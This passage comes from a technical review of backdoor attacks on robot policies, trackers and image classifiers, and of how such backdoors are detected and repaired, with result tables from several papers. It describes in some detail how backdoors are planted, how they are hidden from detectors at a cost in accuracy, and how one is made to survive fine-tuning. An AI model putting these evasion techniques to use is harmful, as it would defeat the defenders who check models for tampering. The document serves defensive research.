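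Fu and colleagues also tested *BadVLA* on a physical arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger and 30 runs per condition. A policy with no backdoor put strawberries in a bowl in 26 runs, but the backdoored policy did so in only 17 without the trigger, so the attack did visible damage even when the trigger was absent. The backdoored policy succeeded in 1 run with the trigger, and in 15 with the trigger and TrustVLA. On a block-stacking task, it succeeded in 28 runs without the trigger, 1 with it, and 24 with the trigger and TrustVLA. The trigger's effect was much stronger than in the *State Backdoor* experiments on a cheaper arm.

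Calibration needs enough clean runs to show what is normal. In a smaller test on recorded features, TrustVLA's score wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean samples when calibrated on five clean samples and 2.5% when calibrated on 40. A generic method, which measures the distance from the average clean sample and scales each statistic by its normal variation, wrongly flagged 37.0% with five calibration samples and 3.0% with 40. Both methods detected every triggered sample at both calibration sizes. With enough clean data, even a simple distance is nearly as good as TrustVLA's score at detecting these triggers, though it can't show where in the image the trigger is.

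### TMT: learning what clean runs look like

The detector in *TMT* uses two networks trained on clean runs of the suspect policy. It doesn't rely on the trigger occupying a small part of the image.

The first network examines the vectors that enter the policy's language model. During training, it receives a mixture of clean vectors X and random noise, and has to predict the noise minus X. If the mixture contains no noise, the network has no information about the noise, which averages zero, so its best prediction is −X. In use, the detector gives the network unmixed vectors and computes

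score = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (number of entries in X)

where f(X) is the network's prediction. For familiar vectors, X and f(X) nearly cancel out. If an entry of X is 3 and the network predicts −2.9, that entry adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. If the vectors are unfamiliar and it predicts −1, the entry adds 4.

The second network predicts how the vectors change between two neighbouring layers, and its prediction error is the score. The detector raises an alarm if either network's score is above its threshold.

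The team tested TMT on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, using the ten longer tasks in LIBERO. They trained the detector on clean runs of three tasks and tested it on the other seven. This is a hard test because unfamiliar tasks produce unusual features even without a trigger. They compared TMT with ten other methods, most designed for image classifiers, language models or robot failure prediction. They then repeated the comparison, allowing training on clean runs from every task.

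The table gives results for *BadVLA*, with a white patch as the trigger. DeDe tries to reconstruct inputs from their features and flags those it reconstructs badly. DUP-MS combines distance from clean features with statistics about changes between layers. ReDiffuser, LogpZO, RND and FIPER come from research on unusual or failing runs.

| Detector | Detection rate, new tasks | False-rejection rate, new tasks | ROC AUC, new tasks | Detection rate, all tasks known | False-rejection rate, all tasks known | ROC AUC, all tasks known |
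|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0.57% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.6% | 1.000 |
| TrustVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 1.000 | 100% | 0.2% | 1.000 |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 4.0% | 1.000 | 100% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| STRIP | 22.57% | 0% | 0.770 | 30.0% | 3.0% | 0.482 |
| RND | 1.43% | 8.57% | 0.448 | 99.2% | 3.4% | 0.995 |
| DeDe | 0.57% | 3.43% | 0.535 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 0.958 |
| LogpZO | 0% | 2.86% | 0.503 | 100% | 8.8% | 1.000 |
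| FIPER | 0% | 1.71% | 0.000 | 30.4% | 5.0% | 0.894 |
| DUP-MS | 0% | 0.29% | 0.001 | 0% | 63.8% | 0.000 |

The rates for new tasks are all multiples of 1/350, so 0.57% probably means two runs out of 350. TMT and TrustVLA did equally well here. ReDiffuser, which wasn't designed for backdoors, caught every triggered run but made a few more false rejections.

Several other methods failed only on new tasks. When DeDe had clean runs from every task, its detection rate rose from 0.57% to 83.4%, and the rates for RND and LogpZO rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. These methods could distinguish triggered runs from familiar clean ones, but not from clean runs of a task they had never seen. Many more detectors are therefore usable on a robot that repeats the same few tasks than on one that keeps getting new ones.

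### A detector that is almost always wrong

DUP-MS detected no triggered runs, even though its scores separated them from clean runs almost perfectly. Its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.001. Triggered runs therefore almost always scored lower than clean ones, and DUP-MS missed them because it flags high scores. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the ROC AUC to 0.999.

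The defender can't choose the sign this way, because they have only clean runs when they set up the detector. They could flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. That would work if triggered runs scored below almost all clean ones, though it would probably cause more false rejections. *TMT* doesn't test this.

DUP-MS's ROC AUC was still 0.000 when it had clean runs from all the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain why its scores are reversed. The uniformity that Fu and colleagues found may explain it. If the trigger makes a policy's vectors more alike, the triggered vectors may be closer to the average clean vector than most clean vectors are, even though each is far from its own clean version. A detector that measures only distance from the average would then rate triggered runs as more normal than most clean runs.

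A high ROC AUC doesn't guarantee detection either. On GoBA, another backdoor in the comparison, STRIP had a ROC AUC of 0.940 but detected only 4% of triggered runs. Its scores separated triggered runs from clean ones well, but the threshold set from clean runs was far too strict.

### The untargeted attack was the easiest to catch

*TMT* also tests two backdoors whose outcomes the attacker chooses. With GoBA, the trigger is a "toxic box", which the robot picks up instead of the object it was told to fetch. With DropVLA, the robot opens its gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. The table gives detection rates on new tasks, with false-rejection rates in brackets.

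| Detector | *BadVLA* (untargeted) | GoBA (chosen goal) | DropVLA (chosen movement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% (0.57%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| TrustVLA | 100% (0.57%) | 18.0% (50.86%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| ReDiffuser | 100% (4.0%) | 15.14% (0.29%) | 22.8% (0%) |
| STRIP | 22.57% (0%) | 4.0% (0%) | 0.8% (2.0%) |
| FIPER | 0% (1.71%) | 5.14% (1.14%) | 26.0% (0%) |

Every defence in this table except FIPER detected *BadVLA* more easily than the other attacks. On GoBA, TrustVLA flagged half of the clean runs but fewer than a fifth of the triggered ones. An attacker who gives up control of the robot's movements to avoid detection may therefore make the attack easier to detect.

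*TMT* suggests that GoBA is hard to detect because the robot still behaves coherently, approaching an object, grasping it and carrying it away as it would in a clean run. But incoherent behaviour can't be the main reason *BadVLA* was so easy to detect, because TMT, TrustVLA and ReDiffuser all flagged it at the query where the trigger first appeared, before the robot had made a triggered movement. They must have reacted to the input or its features.

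The separation term may explain why those features are so unusual, but a white patch may also stand out more than a box among other objects. TrustVLA also caught Zhou and colleagues' backdoor, which has no separation term, just as reliably. A fair test would use the same trigger with and without the term, which none of these comparisons does.

TMT's result on GoBA also depends on an earlier encounter with the backdoor. Its second network monitors only one pair of layers, which the detector selects after a suspicious run on a familiar task. This selection needs no outside label, but the backdoor must have fired at least once. On new tasks, the second network alone detected 83.43% of GoBA runs and the first alone only 0.57%. A defender who had never encountered the backdoor would therefore get little help from TMT against GoBA on new tasks. Against *BadVLA*, each network detected every triggered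 run by itself.

The paper describes its comparisons as "post-hoc", so any choices the team made after seeing results could favour its own detector. The team also had to adapt most of the competing methods to robots, and another team might have adapted them better. On a physical arm with the GoBA backdoor, TMT and the much simpler RND both detected every triggered run with no false rejections. The result for *BadVLA* is better supported, because Fu and colleagues independently found that attack easy to detect.

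Both TMT and TrustVLA need access to the policy's internal vectors and a supply of runs known to be clean. People who use a policy through a remote service usually can't see its internal vectors. Fu and colleagues also limit their claims to visual triggers in a small region. If the trigger is a filter over the whole picture or part of an object the robot needs, they expect TrustVLA to raise an alarm and stop, since it can't paint over such a trigger. The DropVLA result casts doubt on this for triggers that include words, because TrustVLA hardly ever raised an alarm.

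### Image classifiers and encoders

There is much less evidence for image classifiers. Wu and Zhang tested their untargeted *CUBA* attack against five defences, but none was a feature-based detector, and no one appears to have published a test that includes one. However, researchers have tested feature-based detectors on all-to-all backdoors and on a backdoored encoder.

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues search for triggers in feature space. They found that in backdoored classifiers, triggered images tend to share nearly the same values for a small group of features, regardless of what else is in the image. For each pair of true class and wrong class, their method looks for a slight change to the images and a group of at most 5% of the features. It flags the model if fixing those features at common values causes more than 80% of the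 images to be classified as the wrong class.

The method detected nine of ten CIFAR-10 models with a next-class backdoor and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The next-class rule causes no special difficulty because the method checks every pair of classes separately. Scattered errors would probably be harder to detect, as with Neural Cleanse, because no single wrong class would get 80% of the images.

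*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduces Beatrix, a detector that multiplies pairs of an image's features and compares the products with those of clean images from the predicted class. Suppose clean images have the features (2, 0) or (0, 2), and a triggered image has (2, 2). Each value is ordinary on its own, but their product is 4 instead of 0. Beatrix also uses higher powers of the features, which reveal subtler differences.

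Beatrix detected 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in a targeted attack whose trigger differs from image to image. STRIP and SentiNet did badly on this attack. The result suggests that varied triggers like those of *CUBA* don't necessarily defeat a feature-based detector, although *CUBA*, unlike this attack, is untargeted.

Beatrix decides whether a model has a backdoor by computing a statistic for each class and looking for classes far above the median. This works only if most classes are unaffected. If eight of ten classes have a statistic near 100 and two have one near 5, the median is near 100 and no class stands out. The Beatrix paper acknowledges this problem for all-to-all backdoors and for an attack with eight triggers and several target classes. In the eight-trigger attack, the raw statistics were still much larger for the affected classes. An all-to-all backdoor affects every class,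 so a defender would need a clean model or a fixed threshold for comparison.

Beatrix also worked on encoders with the targeted *BadEncoder* backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 99.8% of triggered images with one encoder and 100% with another, without needing a classifier trained on top of the encoder. This matters for untargeted attacks on encoders because the defender, like the attacker, may not know the final classes. But the test didn't include an encoder attacked with a separation term.

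Other detectors track an image's features through the network's layers. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes an older one, TED, which ranks clean images at each layer by how close their features are to the new image's, then records the rank of the first image from the predicted class. If the model correctly classifies a cat, other cats usually rank near the top at every layer. If a trigger makes the model classify the cat as a truck, the nearest images may be cats in the early layers and trucks only near the end. This method doesn't depend on all triggered images being classified as trucks, so it should also apply when they are misclassified into many different classes.

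TED can fail, however, when the displacement is very large. If a triggered image lies far from all the clean images, one of them is still the nearest, and it may belong to the predicted class by chance. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by estimating how far apart clean images of a class normally are at each layer. An image further away than that gets the worst possible rank, even if its nearest neighbour belongs to the predicted class. This correction seems well suited to a separation attack.

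With five clean images per class, TED++ averaged an ROC AUC of 0.97 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.83 for TED. With only two per class, it averaged 0.95. But none of the nine attacks was untargeted or all-to-all, so the prediction that it would detect separation attacks is untested.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) presents a detector that handles many kinds of triggers but assumes that the attack has a single target class. It groups the features of the training images in each class, computes the difference between each group's average and that of known clean images, and adds this difference to the features of clean images from other classes. If many of those images are then misclassified, the group probably contains poisoned images. The method also requires the poisoned training data,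 which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

Guo and colleagues also found that Beatrix fails when a layer has more than about 9,000 features. A defender may therefore have to choose the layer carefully or reduce the number of features first.

### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about these detectors can try to make triggered features look normal. Beatrix's developers tested this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the feature products of triggered images towards those of clean images in the target class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the weight of this term increases.

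| Weight of the hiding term | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

The paper's claim that evading the detector ruins the model holds at a weight of 1, but an attacker might be satisfied with a weight of 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points and lets almost half of the triggered images through at the stricter threshold. On road signs, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points and Beatrix still catches 93.6% of the triggered images, so how much accuracy an attacker must sacrifice to evade detection depends on the task.

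Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to evade their search. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65% (guessing would give 50%), but the models' clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, and their attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 93.7%.

Even an attacker who controls only the data can make a backdoor harder to detect, with a modest loss of attack success. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents poisoned datasets that weaken the link between trigger and target during training, so that triggered and clean images no longer form separate clusters. When Le and colleagues reproduced one of these attacks on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 87% of triggered images, compared with 100% for BadNets, and did not reduce clean accuracy. TED's ROC AUC was 0.86 on this attack and 0.62 on a second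 attack from Qi, Xie and colleagues' paper. TED++ scored 0.996 and 0.93, so these attacks evade some feature-based detectors but not all of them.

All these attackers had a target class and could hide triggered inputs among its clean images. An attacker who uses a separation term has no such class, but can accept a smaller distance between triggered and clean inputs. The tracker experiments suggest that this might weaken the attack only slightly, because most of the damage to SiamFC occurred at fairly small distances. We don't know whether a detector would detect such a small distance.

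Fu and colleagues ran the closest test on a robot policy. They trained *BadVLA* policies with an extra term that pulls the statistics that TrustVLA monitors towards their clean values. They tested two weights for this term, with 50 clean and 50 triggered runs for each. The trigger still made the undefended policies fail every time, and TrustVLA detected every triggered run with no false alarms.

That is encouraging, but the test did not include the attacker's best options. Fu and colleagues added the hiding term only in the second stage of training. In the original attack, that stage freezes the perception module, so the displacement from the first stage stays in place. They also don't report how close the monitored statistics came to their clean values, so the hiding term may have been too weak. They say their robustness claims do not cover attackers who adapt to TrustVLA.

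*TMT* reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Nobody appears to have trained robot policies with progressively weaker separation terms and measured both how often the robot fails and how often a detector flags the attack.

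## Can the backdoor be removed or disabled?

Someone who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may prefer to repair it because training a replacement is expensive. Some repairs only alter the model's inputs, and others require clean training data. The repair that worked best against a separation attack also required the trigger.

### Changing the input

A trigger can stop working if it looks different from the version used in training, so a defender can try altering every image before the model receives it. Li and colleagues tried this on their backdoored SiamFC++ tracker, with the trigger in the first frame. They randomly shifted the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of each frame. Precision on triggered videos stayed below 40% at every strength tested, compared with 25.5% without the defence and 84.0% on clean videos. When they added random noise instead, precision on triggered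 videos stayed below 30% at every noise level, while precision on clean videos fell as the noise increased.

*BadVLA* reports similar tests on robot policies, with JPEG compression down to 20% quality and four levels of noise. Average attack success never fell below 94.1%. The small drops don't mean that the backdoor got weaker, because the paper's attack success rate also falls when clean performance does, as explained earlier. The lowest rate for any group of tasks was 88.2%, a decrease fully explained by the drop in clean success to 86.7%. The other figures fit this pattern, so the policy must have completed few or no triggered tasks in any of these tests.

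The strongest noise lowered average success on clean tasks from 95.8% to 91.3% without hindering the attack. Fu and colleagues warn that altering the whole image can harm a robot's normal control in this way. Their defence, TrustVLA, paints over only the suspected trigger, but it has to find the trigger first.

### Training further on clean data

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to change the model itself. The defender needs some clean examples with correct labels, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

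Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored tracker for 20 passes through a small clean dataset, using 5% or 10% of the available samples from either the original training data or a different dataset. Fine-tuning raised precision on triggered videos more than the colour changes did, but it was still over 40 points lower than on clean videos in every case.

*BadVLA* planted the backdoor in a policy for one group of tasks and then fine-tuned the policy on the other groups. Before this fine-tuning, the policy couldn't do any of the new tasks, even without the trigger. Afterwards, it did most of them well when the trigger was absent, and average attack success was between 90.6% and 97.9%, depending on which group the backdoor was planted in. These averages include the original group, where the figures didn't change. For the new tasks alone, the averages range from about 87% to 98%.

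The lowest single figure, 71.2%, again reflects poor clean performance. After fine-tuning on the tasks with different goals, a policy backdoored on the longer tasks completed only 70.0% of the new tasks without the trigger, and the trigger still made it fail every time.

Training on clean data can leave a model's response to a trigger mostly unchanged. Suppose a model computes a score as 2a + 5b, where feature a responds to the object in the picture and feature b responds only to the trigger. On clean images b is zero, so changing the 5 would not affect the score or the loss. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, so it doesn't change the 5. If b is zero because a ReLU replaced a negative number with zero, a small change to the weights that compute b still gives zero, so those weights may also stay the same.

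A separation attack can displace features that the model also uses for its normal task, not only features that are inactive on clean images. Fine-tuning may then disturb the displacement by accident, but the clean loss does not reward reducing it. The later layers also still receive only clean features, as they did during the attack.

Fine-tuning a model on clean data sometimes disables a backdoor, even when that isn't the aim. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers with five kinds of all-to-all backdoor, using clean images equal to about 5% of the training data. Attack success fell from 84–94% to 3–8%, though in the BadNets patch test clean accuracy also fell, from 94.6% to 85.5%. Results were less consistent for single-target backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After fine-tuning, a patch backdoor still worked on 99.3% of triggered images, while one that blended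 a faint picture over the whole image worked on only 1.0%.

The low attack success rates for all-to-all backdoors may also overstate the repair. A triggered image counts as a success for the attacker only if the model assigns it to the next class. If fine-tuning makes the model choose another wrong class, the rate falls even though the trigger still causes an error. To judge how well an untargeted backdoor has been repaired, we need the model's accuracy on triggered images.

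### A disagreement about *BadVLA*

Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens the *BadVLA* backdoor much more than the original paper reports. After the kind of clean fine-tuning a user might do, the backdoor's average attack success was 38.8% in simulation and 36.6% on real robots. They conclude that fine-tuning easily erases earlier backdoors in robot policies because it changes so many of the model's parameters.

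One attack is designed to survive fine-tuning. The method compares policies before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, identifies the modules that changed least, and trains the backdoor into those modules while freezing the rest. After fine-tuning, the backdoor still succeeded in 91.0% of cases in simulation and 79.8% on real robots.

The choice of module could also explain some of the disagreement. The main *BadVLA* experiments put the separation in a single layer. If a user's fine-tuning doesn't change that layer, the displacement remains intact, but more extensive fine-tuning could undo some of it. Zhou and colleagues also had an interest in showing that a competing attack is fragile. Even by their lower figures, the backdoor still works more than a third of the time after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning isn't a reliable way to remove it.

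### Pruning and distillation

Pruning uses the same idea as the example with feature b. If some neurons respond to the trigger but barely activate on clean images, a defender can delete the neurons that are least active on clean images. Li and colleagues pruned the last layers of the SiamFC++ backbone this way, using clean samples to rank its channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places.

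| Channels removed | Precision, clean video | Precision, triggered video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 25.5% |
| 5% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 43.3% | 21.7% |

Removing the least active 5% of channels lowered precision by 33 points on clean videos and raised it by about one point on triggered ones. Some of those channels were evidently necessary for normal tracking, but the backdoor didn't depend on them.

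Li and colleagues also tried mode connectivity repair. The defender takes two backdoored models, uses clean data to train a curve of weight settings between them, and keeps the model at its midpoint. With 10% of the clean samples, precision was 84.1% on clean videos but only 22.1% on triggered ones, slightly worse than with no repair. They suggest that tracking is more complex than classification, so repairing individual frames isn't enough. They don't test whether the method repaired any individual frames.

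Wu and Zhang tested pruning on their untargeted *CUBA* attack by removing neurons from the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They also tried Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small clean dataset so that its attention maps match those of a second model, the teacher. Attention maps show how strongly an inner layer responds to each part of an image.

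| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, 10% of neurons | 92.41% | 99.61% |
| Pruning, 30% | 86.59% | 88.44% |
| Pruning, 50% | 76.68% | 64.05% |
| Pruning, 70% | 34.78% | 48.98% |
| Pruning, 90% | 25.28% | 17.48% |
| Distillation, 2 epochs | 93.61% | 81.39% |
| Distillation, 6 epochs | 89.85% | 79.22% |
| Distillation, 10 epochs | 77.34% | 66.89% |

Without a repair, the attack succeeded on nearly 99.8% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was about 93.5%. Neither pruning nor distillation removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy acceptable. Pruning half the neurons lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points, and the attack still worked on nearly two thirds of triggered images. Distillation helped most in the first two epochs, when attack success fell by about 18 points with no loss of clean accuracy. The next eight epochs lowered attack success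 by another 14.5 points and clean accuracy by 16.

The last two pruning results can't be right if every wrong answer counts as a success. After 90% pruning, the model misclassified about 75% of clean images, so an attack success rate of 17.48% would mean that it classified triggered images far more accurately than clean ones. Wu and Zhang may have tested the narrow-range version of their attack, in which only a few wrong classes count. If two of the ten classes counted, random guessing would give a success rate of 20%. The table would then understate how often triggered images are misclassified, and the repairs would be even less effective than they appear.

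Wu and Zhang conclude that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons, so that removing one damages the other. That fits the pruning results up to 50%, but ordinary backdoors resist this kind of pruning too. In the all-to-all tests by Mu and colleagues, a similar method left attack success at 66–93%, while attention distillation reduced it to 1–3%. Distillation therefore seems to have worked much less well on *CUBA* than on these backdoors. Varied triggers alone probably don't explain the difference, because distillation reduced attack success to 1.4% on an all-to-all backdoor that also had a different trigger for each image.

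Pruning might work better with a better way of choosing neurons. Adversarial Neuron Pruning finds backdoor neurons by perturbing the model's weights instead of checking which neurons have low activation. In the same all-to-all tests, it reduced attack success to about 1% and kept clean accuracy above 92%. Neither the tracker study nor the *CUBA* paper tested it.

### Finding a substitute for the trigger

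Mu and colleagues propose a repair in which the defender tries to imitate the trigger without knowing it. The defender makes untargeted adversarial examples from clean images, labels them correctly, and fine-tunes the model on them. A second round of fine-tuning on clean images restores accuracy. With a clean dataset, this reduced the attack success rate of each of the five all-to-all backdoors to about 1% or less, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

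The method relies on the finding that adversarial examples for a backdoored model have features similar to those of triggered images. For a backdoor that slightly warps the image, the average distance between the two sets of features was 15.9 for adversarial examples made on the backdoored model and 48.1 for those made on a clean one. If the resemblance holds, training on adversarial examples partly replaces training on triggered images.

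Later work casts doubt on how general this resemblance is. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, also made untargeted adversarial examples for backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the same kind of warping trigger that Mu and colleagues used, the classifiers assigned about 1% of these examples to the backdoor's target class, whereas Mu and colleagues found more than 40%. The two teams trained their models differently, which may have affected the results. Both studied backdoors whose outputs the attacker had chosen, so their experiments don't show whether adversarial examples resemble triggered inputs after a separation attack.

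### Training with the trigger itself

If the defender has the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. *TMT* describes a way to do this for robot policies that doesn't require a clean policy to copy. The backdoored policy behaves well when there is no trigger, so the defender can train it to copy that behavior when the trigger is present.

The defender freezes one copy of the policy as the teacher and trains a second copy, the student. At each step, the teacher chooses a movement from the clean camera image. The defender makes that same movement in two simulated scenes, one with the trigger and one without, which keeps the scenes matched. If the triggered policy controlled its own scene, the robot would soon go off course and the two images would no longer correspond. For each pair of images o (clean) and õ (triggered), the student minimises

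‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

The first part preserves the policy's normal behaviour, and the second teaches it to make the same movement when the trigger is present. The table gives success rates on LIBERO's longer tasks before and after this training.

| Backdoor | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 94.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
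| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

With the defense, the success rate on tasks containing the *BadVLA* trigger rose from 0% to 92.2%, while the success rate on clean tasks fell by 2.2 percentage points. The defense worked just as well against the other two backdoors, whose outcomes the attacker chose. The paper calls these results preliminary, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

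Untargeted backdoors don't seem harder to repair this way than targeted ones. Training the student requires only the correct movement, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker chose the wrong movement or it was arbitrary.

The main limitation is that the defender has to reproduce the trigger, so detection must come first. But the *TMT* detector only flags a suspicious run. Someone would still have to find the object or pattern responsible before building the paired scenes, which may be easy for a white patch but difficult for an ordinary mug on a crowded table.

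### Can other inputs still activate the backdoor?

Removing the effect of one trigger may not remove the whole backdoor. Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers, other changes to an image that activate the same backdoor. They subtracted the average features of clean images from those of triggered images to get a "backdoor direction". For each image, they searched for small pixel changes that made the target class more likely and moved the features in that direction.

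They repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers containing four kinds of backdoor and repeated the search. After attention distillation, the original triggers worked on only 8–10% of images, about what guessing would give, but the alternative triggers still worked on 63–85%. After BAN, a repair that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked on 9–21% of images and the alternatives on 74–87%. They also fine-tuned models on triggered images with correct labels, which is close to what *TMT* does with robot policies. This mostly neutralised the original trigger, except when it differed from image to image, but alternative triggers often still worked.

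It is less clear whether these inputs use what remains of the backdoor. An alternative trigger is also a targeted adversarial example, and models that never had a backdoor are vulnerable to those too. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but they don't report running their search on clean models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63–87% is due to the backdoor. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor, an ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded on 99.9% of images, and their method succeeded on 99.8%. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods reach the backdoor, but ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples would give the same result.

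The alternative triggers are also less convenient for an attacker, because the attacker needs access to the repaired model and must compute a new pattern for every image. Abad and colleagues leave finding a single pattern that works on many images to future work.

All four backdoors in the experiments were targeted at class 0, so the experiments don't test the claim on untargeted backdoors. The problem could well arise after a separation attack. The loss in *TMT* compares only movements, so the repaired policy may still displace the features of triggered images but have learned the right movement for that particular displacement. A patch of another colour or shape might displace them differently and still make the robot fail. A defender could test this by showing a range of patches to the repaired policy and to one that never had a backdoor, then comparing how often each fails.
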